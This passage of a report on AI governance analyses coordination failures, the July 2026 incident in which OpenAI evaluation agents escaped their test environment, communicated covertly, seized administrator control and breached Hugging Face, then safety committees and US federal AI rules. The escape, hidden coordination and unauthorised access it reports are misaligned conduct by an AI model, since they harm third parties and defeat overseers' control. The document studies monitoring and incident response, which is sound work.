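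The independence assumption fits companies poorly, because agreements within a company tend to succeed or fail together. Suppose that in nine companies out of ten the leaders back the safety work, and each team delivers with probability 0.99. In the tenth they don't, and each team delivers with probability 0.59. The average probability that a team delivers is still 0.95, but the chance that all twelve teams deliver is now about 0.80, and for 70 agreements it is about 0.45. The simple formula is too pessimistic when a common cause, such as the leaders' support, affects every team.

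Dependence also makes Bowen's second try less useful. A team that refused because it has no budget will probably refuse again next week. If every refusal is like this, trying again leaves the chance of completing all 70 steps at 0.03.

Alexander (1989), in *Improbable Implementation*, tested the model and found no empirical basis for its probabilities. He also concluded that the model fits only one special case of how policies get carried out, and that success may require organisations to depend on one another. The 3% is therefore an illustration, not an estimate of Oakland's prospects. O'Toole adds that Pressman and Wildavsky fitted the theory to the story afterwards. I think the model is still modestly useful because it shows that a failure rate that looks harmless for one team can be serious for a task that needs all of them.

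When an agreement failed in Oakland, a missing approval could hold up the building work, which everyone would notice. At an AI company, engineers can often keep training, testing and releasing a model when a safety step is missing, unless a release gate blocks them, so the failure may stay hidden until something goes wrong.

### Who knew what before the Hugging Face breach

In July 2026, during an internal cybersecurity evaluation, OpenAI's models got past the restrictions on their test environment and broke into the systems of Hugging Face, the model-sharing site. On August 26, OpenAI published *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026) and a technical report, which together let readers trace who knew what and when.

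In late May, an internal team at OpenAI saw an agent (a model that carries out tasks by itself) using an improvised message board where agents were communicating. The team also saw agents reach the internet without permission. OpenAI does not name the team in its account or say what the team did with the information.

On June 27, a monitoring tool raised an alert. Responders traced the activity to a cybersecurity evaluation and found that agents were using the message board, so they understood much of what was happening. The on-call staff advised that the evaluation could continue.

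Late on July 4, the agents' activity knocked out an internal service, and responders opened a security incident the next day. After finding that agents had gained administrator-level control of the service, they took it offline, revoked the agents' credentials and brought up a rebuilt version. The June responders had identified the message board eight days earlier, but the leaders responsible for detection and response did not know about it or understand what the communication between agents meant. OpenAI restarted its cybersecurity evaluations on July 7.

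The agents were back on the internet by July 8 and compromised parts of Hugging Face's systems between July 11 and 13. Hugging Face announced a break-in on July 16. OpenAI contacted Hugging Face the next day, but as a customer asking whether the break-in had affected its data. Forlini (2026) points out in *OpenAI, independent firms publish reports on rogue AI attack on Hugging Face* that OpenAI didn't know for a week that its own agents were responsible.

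The wider response began on July 19, after another alert. About five and a half hours after that alert, responders began stopping the evaluation. On July 20 they found Hugging Face credentials among the agents' files and made the connection, and on July 21 OpenAI publicly disclosed its part. Teams from across the company now joined the response and reported regularly to executives. By July 23 staff had reported that all work with the main model's family was shut down, but on July 29 OpenAI found and shut down one more version. This suggests that nobody had a complete list of where these models were running.

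Nearly all of this history comes from OpenAI. METR and Redwood Research, another AI safety research organisation, investigated the agents' behaviour independently, but according to Forlini, OpenAI asked them to look only at July 7 to 13. So their investigation can't confirm or correct OpenAI's account of the warnings in May and June.

OpenAI's two accounts also differ on how much the company should have understood. OpenAI wrote in the blog post that some early signals "should have triggered an earlier response", but in the technical report it wrote only that they "could have". In the report, OpenAI therefore conceded that staff could have acted earlier, but not that they had good enough reason to.

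Both sentences mention the benefit of hindsight, which does matter here. Models often try to cheat on tests, and the important signs are easy to pick out once the outcome is known. That is a fair defence of the team in May, which may have seen one odd result among many, but a weaker one of the decision on June 27, when responders had already connected an alert to agents that were communicating and moving through the network.

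Stopping the evaluation was also an easier coordination problem than Oakland's in one respect, because any one group with the authority to stop it would have been enough. If the groups involved in late May, on June 27 and on July 5 had each had an independent 50% chance of stopping the evaluation, all three would have failed only one time in eight. But the chances weren't independent. The leaders on July 5, at least, decided without the information others had already seen, so having three groups look at the problem gave OpenAI much less protection than it would have if their chances had been independent.

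### A security problem or a management problem

OpenAI attributes part of the failure to how it classified incidents. In *The Hugging Face incident and other third-party impact from misaligned models*, OpenAI says it first understood the breach mainly as a security issue, but later concluded that *misalignment*, meaning behaviour that departs from what the developers intended, had driven it. OpenAI adds in the technical report that new kinds of agent behaviour don't always fit the usual categories of safety or security incident, and that recognising them can take expertise from several specialist teams.

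The July 5 response fits this explanation well. Security staff found a weakness, closed it and let the work restart, which is a sensible way to handle an ordinary break-in. But this did not explain why agents in separate tests were cooperating, a question alignment researchers were better placed to answer. Within days of the restart, the agents had found another way out.

Others blame management. *Don't Let 'Misaligned' and 'Rogue' Agents Obscure Corporate Accountability* (Nguyen, Meyer and colleagues, 2026) argues that investigators who focus on the models' behaviour will overlook the design of the test environment and management's decisions. California's attorney general, Rob Bonta, similarly alleges in a lawsuit that the attack was foreseeable because OpenAI chose to run models it knew to be dangerous in a flawed test environment without adequate oversight (TRT Haber, *OpenAI'a yapay zeka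 modellerinin geliştirme sürecindeki güvenlik eksiklikleri nedeniyle dava açıldı*).

The disagreement affects what would fix the problem. Better hand-offs would help a lot if the responders simply lacked one another's information, but they would leave the main cause in place if managers had knowingly accepted thin oversight. OpenAI's dates can't settle this, because they mostly cover what responders knew, not what managers had decided before the tests began. Both explanations could also be true. OpenAI is probably not a special case. According to Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach*, Anthropic and Meta have both since said that their models hacked real-world systems during pre-release testing.

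### Rules that stop at the product

OpenAI had stronger safeguards for its products than for the evaluation that went wrong. Some of the difference was deliberate and reasonable, because testing the most harm a model could do requires switching off the filters that block dangerous requests. But such a test can still include a monitor that reads the model's reasoning and alerts a person, since it can do that without changing the result.

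OpenAI already ran monitors of this kind on many of its training runs and on most of its staff's use of coding agents, but not on these evaluations. The company estimates that its current monitoring would have alerted the security team more than a day before the models breached Hugging Face. It now requires monitoring whenever a model at least as capable as GPT‑5.6 Sol, one of the two models involved, can use tools during training or evaluation.

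European law has a similar gap. Article 55 of the EU AI Act requires developers of the most capable general-purpose models to secure them and to report serious incidents without undue delay. As The Next Web's *OpenAI says earlier signals could have prevented the Hugging Face breach* explains, these duties begin when a developer places a model on the market. The model that did most of the damage in that breach was a research model that OpenAI never put on sale. A company that copied its internal procedures from the Act could follow them all and still have none for a model like this one.

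Better coordination can't fix this kind of gap, because the framework doesn't include the missing duty. The company has to change what triggers the rule. It could apply the rule to any model above a stated level of capability that can run code or reach a network, whether or not customers will ever use it. Research teams would then have the same duties as product teams, and would need the staff and computing power to meet them.

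### Hand-offs, logs and escalation rules

OpenAI plans to centralise its incident response by adding a misalignment protocol to its existing AI Safety Incident Response Plan. The protocol will define which behaviours staff must escalate, how severe each one is, and which teams must join the response. It will also specify who has the authority to pause work, isolate systems, notify outsiders and approve a restart. Settling this in advance is sensible, because people who have to work out their authority during an incident give AI agents more time to act.

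The most basic fix is to give each duty one owner. This makes Bowen's second try more likely, because someone is responsible for noticing that the first try failed, though the task still needs as many agreements as before. When the infrastructure team at the coding-assistant company forgets to supply the isolated machines, the head of security testing finds out within a day and asks again. If both teams owned the duty, they might not find out until launch day. The owner also needs enough authority to insist that other teams do their part. Without it, the arrangement only determines who gets blamed when they don't.

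When work passes from one team to another, a good written hand-off records what the first team found, what it left unresolved, what the next team must do and by when, and who has accepted the job. The first team keeps the job until somebody accepts it. Before the restart of July 7, for example, a hand-off from the security responders might have included the open question "why are agents in separate tests communicating?" and the name of a researcher who had to answer it first. That would only have worked if the responders had known about the message board. A shared log could have given them that information.

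A shared incident log is a single place where every team records odd behaviour, including behaviour that seems harmless. If the team in May had made an entry, the responders on June 27 could have searched for similar cases and found that the problem was a month old. The leaders on July 5 would have had two earlier entries to read. For this to work, people have to describe the same behaviour in the same words, and someone needs the job of reading the log and looking for patterns.

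Escalation rules specify who must be told, about what, and how soon. "Escalate serious concerns promptly" is a poor rule because it leaves a tired engineer to decide at night what counts as serious. A better rule would be "If agents in separate tests communicate without permission, tell the heads of security and alignment within an hour, and pause the tests until both approve a restart." Under that rule, the on-call staff of June 27 would not have had to judge how dangerous the message board was. The two heads might still have judged it harmless and restarted the tests, but they would have made that decision knowing the facts.

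OpenAI has already adopted one rule that is nearly this specific. For the most severe alerts, it expects responders to pause the activity if they can't establish within 30 minutes that the alert is false. In June the evaluation continued because nobody had decided that it must stop. Under the new rule, if the alert had counted as severe enough, responders would have been expected to pause the evaluation if they were still unsure after 30 minutes. OpenAI is also working on tools that would end an evaluation automatically if nobody answers the alert.

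Such a rule makes every false alert disruptive. Suppose monitors check 20,000 test runs a day and wrongly flag one in 2,000 as severe. Staff would get ten false alerts a day, spread around the clock, and would have to clear each within half an hour or interrupt somebody's research. Teams that get enough false alerts may start to ignore them, as Leest and colleagues found with badly tuned monitoring. Grading alerts by severity helps, but the people who set the grades will be under pressure to put few alerts in the top grade.

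There is some early evidence on the new arrangements. Business Today's *OpenAI strengthens AI safety checks after models attempt unexpected actions during training* reports that OpenAI replayed the July activity through its expanded monitoring. In the replay, the system alerted the security team about 30 minutes after the agents got out, more than 30 hours before they breached Hugging Face. This was a fairly easy test, because OpenAI had used what it learned from the incident to improve its monitors' detection of this kind of behaviour. A real case in September is more convincing. A model reached the internet during training, the monitoring flagged it within 15 minutes, and a person began to review the alert three minutes later.

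Both results are about how fast OpenAI notices a problem. On June 27 the company did notice one, and the failure came when the people who had investigated it let the test continue. A company could learn more from unannounced drills, in which it plants a realistic warning sign in a test run and records how long the warning takes to reach someone who can stop the run, and whether that person stops it.

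Escalation rules should also cover people outside the company. SMARTmania's *OpenAI varuje před čínskými modely* reports that OpenAI's models got into several Australian government websites without permission during training in June. OpenAI apologised on September 28 and admitted that it should have given the authorities its first findings sooner. Such a delay would be harder to excuse under a rule that names the outside contact and sets a deadline for the first call, even when the facts are incomplete. OpenAI is setting up a working group of independent Australian experts, due to recommend improvements to incident notification by the end of 2026.

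## Why safety committees stop working

An escalation rule covers only the situations that somebody foresaw. Companies and governments usually hand the rest to a committee. At the coding-assistant company, the safety committee would settle conflicts between units, such as when the security team wants four days to test a version and the product team wants to ship it tomorrow because it fixes a serious bug. It would also interpret the rules, for example by deciding whether a change to the assistant's hidden instructions creates a new version that needs the ransomware test.

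The decision is harder if one of the 3,000 attempts in that test succeeds. The best estimate of the success rate is then 0.03%, below the pass mark of 0.1%, but the true rate could be as high as about 0.16% at 95% confidence. The version probably meets the standard, but the test hasn't shown that it does. The committee could order more attempts, demand better safeguards, or accept the risk and record why. If it accepts the risk because engineers have promised a new safeguard within a month, it has to check a month later that the safeguard exists.

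An inactive committee can be worse than none because people stop raising a question once they believe somebody is dealing with it, as with Brunsson's council for gender equality.

### A council that never formed

Pakistan's federal cabinet approved a National Artificial Intelligence Policy in July 2025. A National AI Council was supposed to oversee the policy, coordinate federal and provincial bodies, guide spending from a National AI Fund and provide ethical oversight. PhoneWorld's *Pakistan Begins Process to Establish First National Artificial Intelligence Council* reported that by February 2026 the IT ministry had received most of the nominations for members and planned to formally establish the council once it had the rest. Dawn's *Stalled rollout* (2026), an editorial from the same month, described the council as in limbo amid concerns that its structure was too bureaucratic. The editorial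 also criticized the provinces for not yet responding meaningfully to the policy.

The council had probably not formed by the autumn. In September, IANS's *Pakistan lacks resources, mechanisms to achieve its ambitious AI plans* cited a European Times report that the government had not yet established it. IANS is an Indian news agency, so its coverage of Pakistan's government deserves some caution. On October 27 a minister described the government's AI programmes to the Senate, and Radio Pakistan's *Govt implementing national AI ecosystem, Senate informed* (2026) doesn't mention the council. That is weak evidence, since a short news report could easily leave it out.

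The plan for the council made delay likely. It called for ten senior officials, in addition to any outside experts: the IT minister, the top civil servants of three ministries and all four provinces, and the heads of two public bodies. If the ministry waits for every nomination, the council can't start until the last one arrives. The provinces' slow response may have made this worse, and without a council the federal government has no regular meeting where it can press them for an answer.

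A council that includes the provinces can still be formed. In July 2026, Pakistan's prime minister set up a population council with the chief ministers of all four provinces as members, a list of tasks and at least two meetings a year (Khan, 2026, *PM forms National Population Council to address growing population*). The prime minister chairs it, whereas the IT minister was to chair the AI council. A more powerful chair may have helped, but one comparison can't establish that. A simpler fix would be to set the date of the AI council's first meeting in advance and let it start with half its seats filled.

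### A panel that stopped meeting

India's committee on AI and copyright worked quickly at first. Copyright is not a safety issue in the usual sense, but the dates of the committee's decline are unusually well documented. A department of the commerce ministry set it up on April 28, 2025 to decide whether the Copyright Act of 1957 was adequate for AI. The committee met every two weeks while it prepared its first working paper, which it completed in December 2025. In that paper, it proposed letting developers train models on any lawfully accessed copyrighted work in return for paying the owners through a central body.

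The committee said that a second paper, on AI-generated content, would follow in two months. Meetings became less frequent, and three members told Hindustan Times that the committee had not met since June 2026 (*Centre's AI and copyright committee falls silent, second paper overdue by months*, 2026). Nearly ten months after the first paper, the second had not appeared and had no new release date. The department had not published a final version of the first paper either, although public comments closed on February 6. An official on the committee did not respond to the newspaper's questions, so this account gives only the members' side.

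One member thought that the government had lost interest and pointed out that the public was no longer pushing much. This fits the view of Christensen and colleagues that talk changes practice only if people demand follow-up. The members Hindustan Times named also had other jobs, in ministries, an industry body, legal practice and a university. People with other work can easily postpone a paper that nobody is asking for.

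In July, before the policy was finished, the Delhi High Court held in an interim order that OpenAI's use of a news agency's content for training was fair dealing under Indian law. The agency has appealed. Courts would have had to hear the case anyway, but a finished policy could have given Parliament something to act on before the ruling.

### Missing papers and advice that leaders can ignore

A committee can also meet on schedule and decide very little because nobody gives it reliable information. In winter 2022, OpenAI's chief executive told its board that a joint safety committee with Microsoft had approved three "somewhat controversial" enhancements to GPT-4, according to *The Fall and Rise of Sam Altman*, a summary of a book excerpt by the Wall Street Journal reporter Keach Hagey. Helen Toner, a board member, later learned that the committee had approved only one. If the committee had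 sent its written decisions directly to the board, the directors could have spotted the difference immediately.

A safety committee's papers can be poor even when they arrive on time. OpenAI's Safety Advisory Group receives a scorecard of a model's risks and advises the company's leaders. In 2024 the Sun Journal reported that some of OpenAI's safety staff had felt pressure to rush the tests on a new model to meet a May launch date. An advisory group that sees only the scores can't easily tell whether the staff had enough time to look for problems.

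The group also had limited powers. When OpenAI created it in December 2023, ETV Bharat reported that the group would review safety reports and send them to the leadership and the board at the same time. The leadership would decide, and the board could reverse the decision. OpenAI also has a Safety and Security Committee with a formally stronger role, but the campaign group Not For Private Gain (2026) says only that it "supposedly" has an effective approval right over releases.

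Advice can influence leaders if they have to answer it in writing and the board sees both documents, because overruling the advisers then takes some courage. It becomes useless when leaders can ignore it without telling anyone.

Google announced an external council on AI ethics on March 26, 2019. Employees and outside critics objected to one member, the president of a conservative think tank, and Google dissolved the council on April 4, before it had given any advice. The council was easy to abolish because no product needed its approval.

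### Models that skipped the Deployment Safety Board

The joint committee in Hagey's account was the Deployment Safety Board, which had more formal authority than Google's council. Microsoft (2023) described the board in its October response to the UK AI Safety Summit. Microsoft and OpenAI had agreed on capability thresholds, and a model that reached one needed a review before its first release or its use in another product. The companies had set up this process in 2021 and used it on several models, including GPT-4.

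In 2022 Microsoft tested a new version of Bing in India that some OpenAI employees believed contained GPT-4, which had not yet been released. Daniel Kokotajlo, who left OpenAI's governance division in April 2024, described the test to the New York Times that June (story carried by the NZ Herald). He had heard that Microsoft did not get the board's approval. He said the board did nothing to stop a wider rollout after learning of the test from reports that Bing was behaving strangely. Fortune (2023) had found a complaint from a user in India dated November 23, 2022.

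Microsoft spokesperson Frank Shaw denied the story, saying that the Indian tests had not used GPT-4 or any other OpenAI model and that a predecessor to the safety board had approved the first release based on GPT-4 in early 2023. The year before this denial, Microsoft had told Semafor that it began testing a chat feature in India in late 2020, using "earlier models". Platformer's *What aren’t the OpenAI whistleblowers saying?* warned readers looking for jaw-dropping allegations that this was Kokotajlo's only specific complaint in the article and that Microsoft disputed it.

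Nearly two years later, Microsoft changed its account. On April 7, 2026, the New Yorker reported that OpenAI had advised against the test and that Microsoft had gone ahead without clearance from the board. The investigation drew on internal documents and more than 100 interviews. Microsoft then confirmed that it had tested GPT-4 on Bing in India, according to Madhyamam's *India was first GPT-4 test market without users knowing, report claims* (2026).

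If Madhyamam is right, that settles which model Microsoft used, but Madhyamam doesn't report that Microsoft also admitted to lacking approval. The evidence for the bypass still comes mainly from people at OpenAI and the documents the New Yorker saw. It is also unclear which body should have reviewed the test in 2022, because Shaw mentions a predecessor.

The bypass stayed hidden from OpenAI's directors too. Windows Central, citing the Wall Street Journal, reports that an independent director learned of the test from an employee after a board meeting where the chief executive hadn't mentioned it. The safety board apparently relied on the companies to bring it their models, so it had no independent way to discover a model they hadn't submitted.

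A team can also skip a committee's review by accident. In April 2024, researchers at Microsoft's Beijing laboratory published a model called WizardLM-2 for anyone to download, then removed it within hours. They said they had "accidentally missed" the safety testing Microsoft requires. According to Slashdot's *Microsoft Takes Down AI Model Published by Beijing-Based Researchers*, which reposts a story from The Information, company policy required the Deployment Safety Board to approve any model before publication. A Slashdot reader linked to what appeared to be a surviving copy, so the model may have remained available after its removal.

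An honest mistake and a deliberate bypass call for different responses from managers, but the same technical control would help with both. The publishing system could block the release of any model without a recorded approval, as the fail-closed designs do. Somebody with enough access could still override the block, but they would have to do so knowingly and leave a record.

### Whether more meetings help

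Researchers can study whether a committee's activity matters by looking at audit committees, the groups of company directors who oversee financial reporting. If a company has to correct its published accounts, the correction (called a restatement) is public, so researchers can count failures.

Abbott, Parker and Peters (2004), in *Audit Committee Characteristics and Restatements*, examined 88 restatements of annual results that involved no allegations of fraud, along with similar companies that had not restated. Companies with independent or more active audit committees were less likely to restate. *The effect of audit committee performance on earnings quality* tested five committee characteristics, including independence and activity. Its main finding was that larger committees were associated with fewer restatements.

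A correlation between meetings and restatements doesn't show that the meetings prevented any restatements. Suppose that meetings have no effect, and that half of 1,000 imaginary companies are well run and half are badly run. The restatement rate is 2% among the well-run companies and 10% among the badly run ones. If 80% of the well-run companies have active committees, compared with 20% of the badly run ones, the restatement rate will be 3.6% among companies with active committees and 8.4% among the rest.

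| | Well-run companies | Badly run companies | Restatements | Rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Active committee | 400 | 100 | 8 + 10 = 18 | 3.6% |
| Inactive committee | 100 | 400 | 2 + 40 = 42 | 8.4% |

Companies with active committees restate their accounts less than half as often as other companies, even though the meetings do nothing. Researchers can reduce the distortion caused by differences in management by comparing companies of similar size and industry, but good management is hard to measure and is likely to differ even between companies that look alike.

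Other errors could have the opposite effect, making active committees look worse than they are. A committee may meet more often because it has found trouble. A restatement also requires somebody to notice the mistake, so a diligent committee might cause a restatement where a less diligent one would have missed the mistake.

A rule that forced some companies' committees to meet more often would provide stronger evidence, because researchers could compare the change in restatements at those companies with the change at companies whose committees already met often enough. Even then, the result might depend on what the committees did with the extra time. AI safety committees are harder to study because there is no agreed equivalent of a restatement to count. The audit studies make it reasonable to ask for regular meetings, but they don't justify using the number of meetings as a measure of safety.

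### Rules that keep a committee working

The easiest way to keep a committee meeting is to fix its schedule in advance. Once the year's dates are in everyone's calendar, meetings go ahead unless someone cancels them. If the chair has to call each one, the committee can stop meeting without anyone deciding to end it. India's panel may have stopped this way, since its members described sporadic sessions and a loss of interest but no decision to disband.

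If a committee's *quorum*, the number of members who must be present for a decision to count, is too high, absences will often prevent it from making decisions. Suppose nine members each attend 80% of meetings, independently of one another. At least seven will be present only 74% of the time, so a committee with a quorum of seven would be unable to make decisions at about one meeting in four. At least five will be present 98% of the time, but a low quorum could let the product managers meet without the security specialists. The coding-assistant company could require five members, including at least one from security. Named deputies would also help if they could vote.

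A *secretariat*, the staff who run a committee's business, collects the papers, records decisions and follows up on unfinished work. In a small company this might be one person working one day a week. The job needs time set aside for it, since the people who should write the papers usually have products to finish. The secretariat should also get test results from the testers themselves and send the committee's decisions directly to the board.

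The company should specify exactly what the committee can stop and exactly which events require its approval. If approval is required "before release", a team could avoid it by calling its launch a test. Requiring approval "before anyone outside the company can use the model" would cover even a limited trial in one country.

Deadlines matter most when there is also a rule for what happens if the committee misses one. If a release may go ahead after ten days without an answer, the product team loses nothing when the committee is inactive. If the release has to wait, the product team will complain to the leadership about every missed meeting. The second rule gives the people most eager to launch a reason to keep the committee meeting, but also a reason to fill it with friendly members, so product managers shouldn't control the appointments.

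If a committee publishes its decisions, outsiders can see that it is still working. Some details will have to stay private, such as the prompts that got the assistant to write ransomware, but the company could still publish the date, the question, the decision and any conditions. If publishing even this would expose security weaknesses, the committee can send the full record to the board and publish only how many cases it approved, refused or sent back.

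### Slow decisions and shared blame

Critics argue that committees slow work down and leave nobody responsible. If a committee meets every four weeks, a question that comes up at a random moment waits two weeks on average, or six if the committee first asks for more information. In a company that releases a new version every month, the committee would often be discussing a version that has already been replaced.

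Shared responsibility can also make a review less thorough than one person's, because each reviewer may rely on the others. In an example with invented figures, a single reviewer who knows that everything depends on the review skips the technical appendix 10% of the time. If there are five reviewers, and each assumes the others will read the appendix and so has only an independent 10% chance of reading it, nobody reads it 59% of the time.

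A committee is better suited than a single executive to settling disputes between units. The executive may have a bonus that depends on the launch or may not understand biology, and an executive who heads one of the units would find it hard to settle the conflict fairly. Giving every decision to one executive would still be faster and make blame easier to assign. Committees are badly suited to emergencies such as OpenAI's alert on June 27, when the responders could not have waited for a monthly meeting.

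A sensible division of authority would let on-call staff pause work immediately, let owners decide routine cases under written rules, and send only disputes and unclear cases to the committee. For each case, one named member would read all the evidence and recommend a decision, and the minutes would record how everyone voted. The chair could call an urgent meeting within a day. These changes would reduce delays and make it harder for members to avoid personal responsibility for the group's decisions, though a company could still send the committee so many cases that it approves them without much thought.

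### A test for a committee's records

A reader with access to the records should start with a list of what the company released, or of what the government promised, rather than with the committee's minutes, because a model that never went to the committee won't appear in them. The reader should then work through five questions.

1. Did the committee hold its last three scheduled meetings with a quorum, and is there a date for the next one?
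2. For the last ten releases or other events that needed a decision, is there a decision dated before each event?
3. Did the members receive the test results or other evidence early enough to read them, and do the minutes record any questions about them?
4. Has the committee ever refused, delayed or changed something? If one case in ten deserved a refusal, the chance of finding none among 40 independent cases would be only about 1.5%. A clean record could still be innocent if teams fix their problems before they apply, so the reader should look for earlier drafts and failed tests.
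5. Pick a condition that the committee set at least six months ago. Did somebody meet it by the deadline, and if not, what did the committee do?

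## How national AI frameworks reach ministries and agencies

A government's framework usually passes through more offices than a company's before it changes anyone's work. A president or cabinet adopts the framework, and a lead ministry turns it into instructions. Each agency then has to find money and staff, write its own procedure, and report publicly on what it did.

US rules on the federal government's own use of AI reach data scientists at the Internal Revenue Service (IRS), the tax agency, through several levels of government. President Trump signed an executive order on AI in January 2025. In April, the Office of Management and Budget (OMB), the White House office that oversees agency spending and operations, sent instructions to the heads of departments and agencies. Within the IRS, which is part of the Treasury, a research unit compiles the agency's list of AI uses, and programme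 managers and data scientists check those uses.

At the IRS, the failure came near the end of the chain, in documenting data checks. FedScoop's *Data documentation for IRS’s AI use cases is lacking, watchdog finds* (2026) describes an inspector general's review of five AI uses. Staff said they had checked data quality, but four of the five uses had no testing documentation. Managers agreed that better records would help but had not made them a priority. The checks may have been thorough, but nobody outside the team could confirm that, and a new employee could not repeat them.

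### Front-line discretion and unclear orders

The political scientist Michael Lipsky argued in *Street-Level Bureaucracy* (1980) that teachers, police officers, welfare workers and other front-line officials make policy as well as carry it out. They have more cases than they can handle properly, the rules don't fit every case, and supervisors see few of their decisions. So they develop routines, such as sorting people into rough categories or spending most of their time on the easy cases, and these routines become the policy that the public experiences.

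FedTech's *Amid Historic Staffing Lows, AI Augments Federal Workers* (2026) reports that the US agency overseeing the Medicare and Medicaid health insurance programs processes 4 to 5 million claims a day and has about 500 fraud investigators. That is at least 8,000 claims per investigator per day, so the agency uses about 250 models to pick out suspicious ones. Under a rule that "a person must review the AI's output", the amount of review would depend on how much time the investigators had.

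Richard Matland's *Synthesizing the Implementation Literature* (1995) explains why the same kind of order can succeed in one place and fail in another. What a policy needs in order to work depends on its ambiguity, meaning how unclear its goals or methods are, and its conflict, meaning how much the organisations involved disagree about it. The AI examples below are this report's illustrations.

| | Low conflict | High conflict |
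|---|---|---|
| Low ambiguity | Administrative: the outcome depends on resources. Example: appoint a chief AI officer. | Political: the outcome depends on power. Example: switch off a tool that a department relies on. |
| High ambiguity | Experimental: the outcome depends on local conditions. Example: work out how to test a chatbot for fairness. | Symbolic: the outcome depends on which local coalition is stronger. Example: make a disputed immigration tool "trustworthy". |

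More money should help an agency that agrees with a clear order but has no staff to carry it out, though it would do little to make an agency switch off a tool it wants to keep. Where nobody yet knows how to run a good fairness test, strict enforcement may produce only paperwork. Agencies would learn more by trying different tests and comparing the results.

Making an order clearer can also create conflict, because officials who accepted a vague goal may object once they see what it requires of them. For example, a seemingly administrative order such as "List your high-impact AI systems" becomes political if every system on the list needs months of extra work.

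### What governments require of their own AI

The OECD's *Digital Government Outlook 2026* reports that 33 of 36 member countries had a strategy for AI in government and 30 had at least one institution responsible for governing its use. Far fewer had controls that would change an official's work: 14 required a risk assessment before deployment, 12 had internal committees to review AI use, and 11 audited systems after deployment. At least 16 countries therefore had a responsible institution but did not require a risk assessment.

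The figures cover 2023 and 2024, before many duties under the EU AI Act applied, and many governments told the OECD that further controls were coming. Germany and the United States did not take part. The survey relies on governments' own answers about what they require, so agencies could be doing the assessments in fewer than 14 countries.

*Parallel Audit on AI* (2026), from EUROSAI, the European organisation of national audit offices, examines fewer countries more closely. It covers 12, from Estonia to Israel. The participating offices chose nine topics by vote and expanded them into more than 92 questions. Israel's office coordinated the work, which ran from May 2024 to December 2025. Not every office could answer every question, so many of the percentages are based on 8 to 11 countries.

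About 90% of the countries that answered had put a specific authority in charge of carrying out their AI strategy in the public sector. This was most often a digital government body, though some countries coordinated mainly through a committee of several ministries. Half still named governance and coordination as a barrier. Every country that answered had a body to oversee AI rules, but only half had published guidelines, and only two of nine required developers to check public systems for bias before deployment.

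The auditors conclude that strategies lead to more action where ownership and coordination between ministries are clear, and that a strategy needs measurable goals. This is plausible, but the audit provides only modest support for it. Nearly all the countries had named an owner, so having one can't by itself explain why some did better than others. Whether ownership is "clear" is also partly the auditors' judgment, and they might be more likely to call it clear where a strategy is going well.

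Most of the measurable goals also aim to get more AI into use. Typical indicators are the numbers of AI graduates, small firms that adopt AI, and public services that use it. A ministry could meet every such target without making any system safer. The auditors found that governments also tend to judge their AI projects by efficiency.

### What US agencies had to do, and did, before 2025

The first Trump administration issued two executive orders on AI, and Congress passed the AI in Government Act in 2020. In *The Bureaucratic Challenge to AI Governance*, Lawrence, Cui and Ho (2023) broke these three texts into 45 legal requirements and searched public sources for evidence that agencies had carried out each one. They could verify fewer than 40% of them.

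They also looked at transparency requirements across up to 220 agencies. Nearly half of the agencies had not published the required inventory of their AI uses, though some of these demonstrably used machine learning. The method can't distinguish work nobody did from work an agency did privately, so the true completion rate was probably higher than the rate they could verify. This caveat doesn't apply to the inventories, because agencies were required to publish them.

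The Government Accountability Office (GAO), which audits federal agencies for Congress, checked 20 of the published inventories and found incomplete or inaccurate data in 15.

Reporting then improved, and a combined list of federal AI uses grew from roughly 700 in 2023 to 2,133 in 2024, according to FedScoop's *The US government’s annual tally of AI uses is on its way*. The 2025 total was about 3,600, but the growth is hard to interpret. According to FedScoop's *Disclosed government AI use increased by 70% in 2025, per OMB*, NASA went from 18 uses to 425 and attributed the jump to more comprehensive reporting, with no major change in its actual use of AI. NASA's rise accounts for more than a quarter of the government's increase that year.

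### The current White House instructions

In April 2025, *Accelerating Federal Use of AI through Innovation, Governance, and Public Trust* (Vought, 2025) replaced a Biden-era memo and kept many of its safeguards. It gave each agency 60 days to name a chief AI officer. Most agencies must also list their AI uses at least once a year and publish the list. The largest agencies need a governance board chaired by a deputy secretary or equivalent, with members from offices such as privacy, budget and civil rights.

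The strictest rules apply to *high-impact* AI, whose output is a principal basis for a decision with a legal, material, binding or significant effect on people's rights or safety. Before deploying it, an agency must test it under realistic conditions and write an impact assessment. The agency must also monitor for harm, train the people who operate the system, provide a fail-safe, and give people a way to appeal. If a system did not meet these minimum practices by April 3, 2026, the agency had to safely stop using it.

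Agencies can legitimately avoid the minimum practices in several ways. The memo lists types of use that count as high-impact unless an official explains in writing to the chief AI officer why a particular system isn't. Small, short pilots are exempt if the chief AI officer certifies them and the agency keeps a central record. The chief AI officer can also waive a requirement that would increase risk overall or seriously obstruct critical work. Agencies must publish summaries of their waivers and of their decisions that a listed use isn't high-impact.

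The memo also pushes agencies to adopt AI faster. In the White House announcement (2025), the federal chief information officer blamed slow adoption largely on "unnecessary bureaucracy". The chief AI officer has to promote AI, check that the agency follows the rules, and decide on waivers. One person can do all three, but an officer whose superiors mainly want more AI will find it easier to grant a waiver than to stop a popular tool.

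### What happened at the April 2026 deadline

In the 2025 inventory, agencies classified 445 uses as high-impact, and Government Executive (2026) reports that 215 of these were at the Department of Veterans Affairs. AI Analytics' *The Federal AI Use Case Inventory* (2026) counts another 110 systems that fell into a listed category but that agencies decided were not high-impact. That is about one exclusion for every four high-impact uses.

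When the AI risk management deadline came, FedScoop asked 28 agencies what they had done (*AI risk management deadline hits federal agencies. Not all were ready*). Veterans Affairs had filled in nine compliance fields for each of its 90 high-impact systems in use, and had retired four others or moved them back to an earlier stage. The Department of Labor said it had paused or ended every use that fell short. NASA said its one high-impact system had proper guardrails, but its inventory showed the independent review was unfinished.

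Other agencies removed the high-impact label from some of their AI systems. The Environmental Protection Agency did this for a records system, and the Department of Energy did it for two Microsoft Copilot products at a national laboratory. These decisions may well have been right. Copilot is a general office assistant, and a laboratory that uses it to draft emails isn't making decisions about anyone's rights. But removing the label also removed the duty to test, and outsiders can't judge the decisions without seeing the written reasons.

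Several large departments had posted no update and did not reply to FedScoop. They included Health and Human Services, which had more AI uses than any other agency, and Homeland Security, whose officers use a face-recognition app in law enforcement. A government shutdown had disrupted Homeland Security for more than 50 days. But agencies had been working on similar requirements since March 2024, as Quinn Anex-Ries of the Center for Democracy & Technology pointed out.

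These results come mostly from agencies' own statements and forms, and the IRS audit is a reason to be cautious about both. The IRS told its inspector general that by November 2026, seven months after the deadline, it would finish impact assessments for the high-impact systems it was already using.

### A loan agency without a governance board

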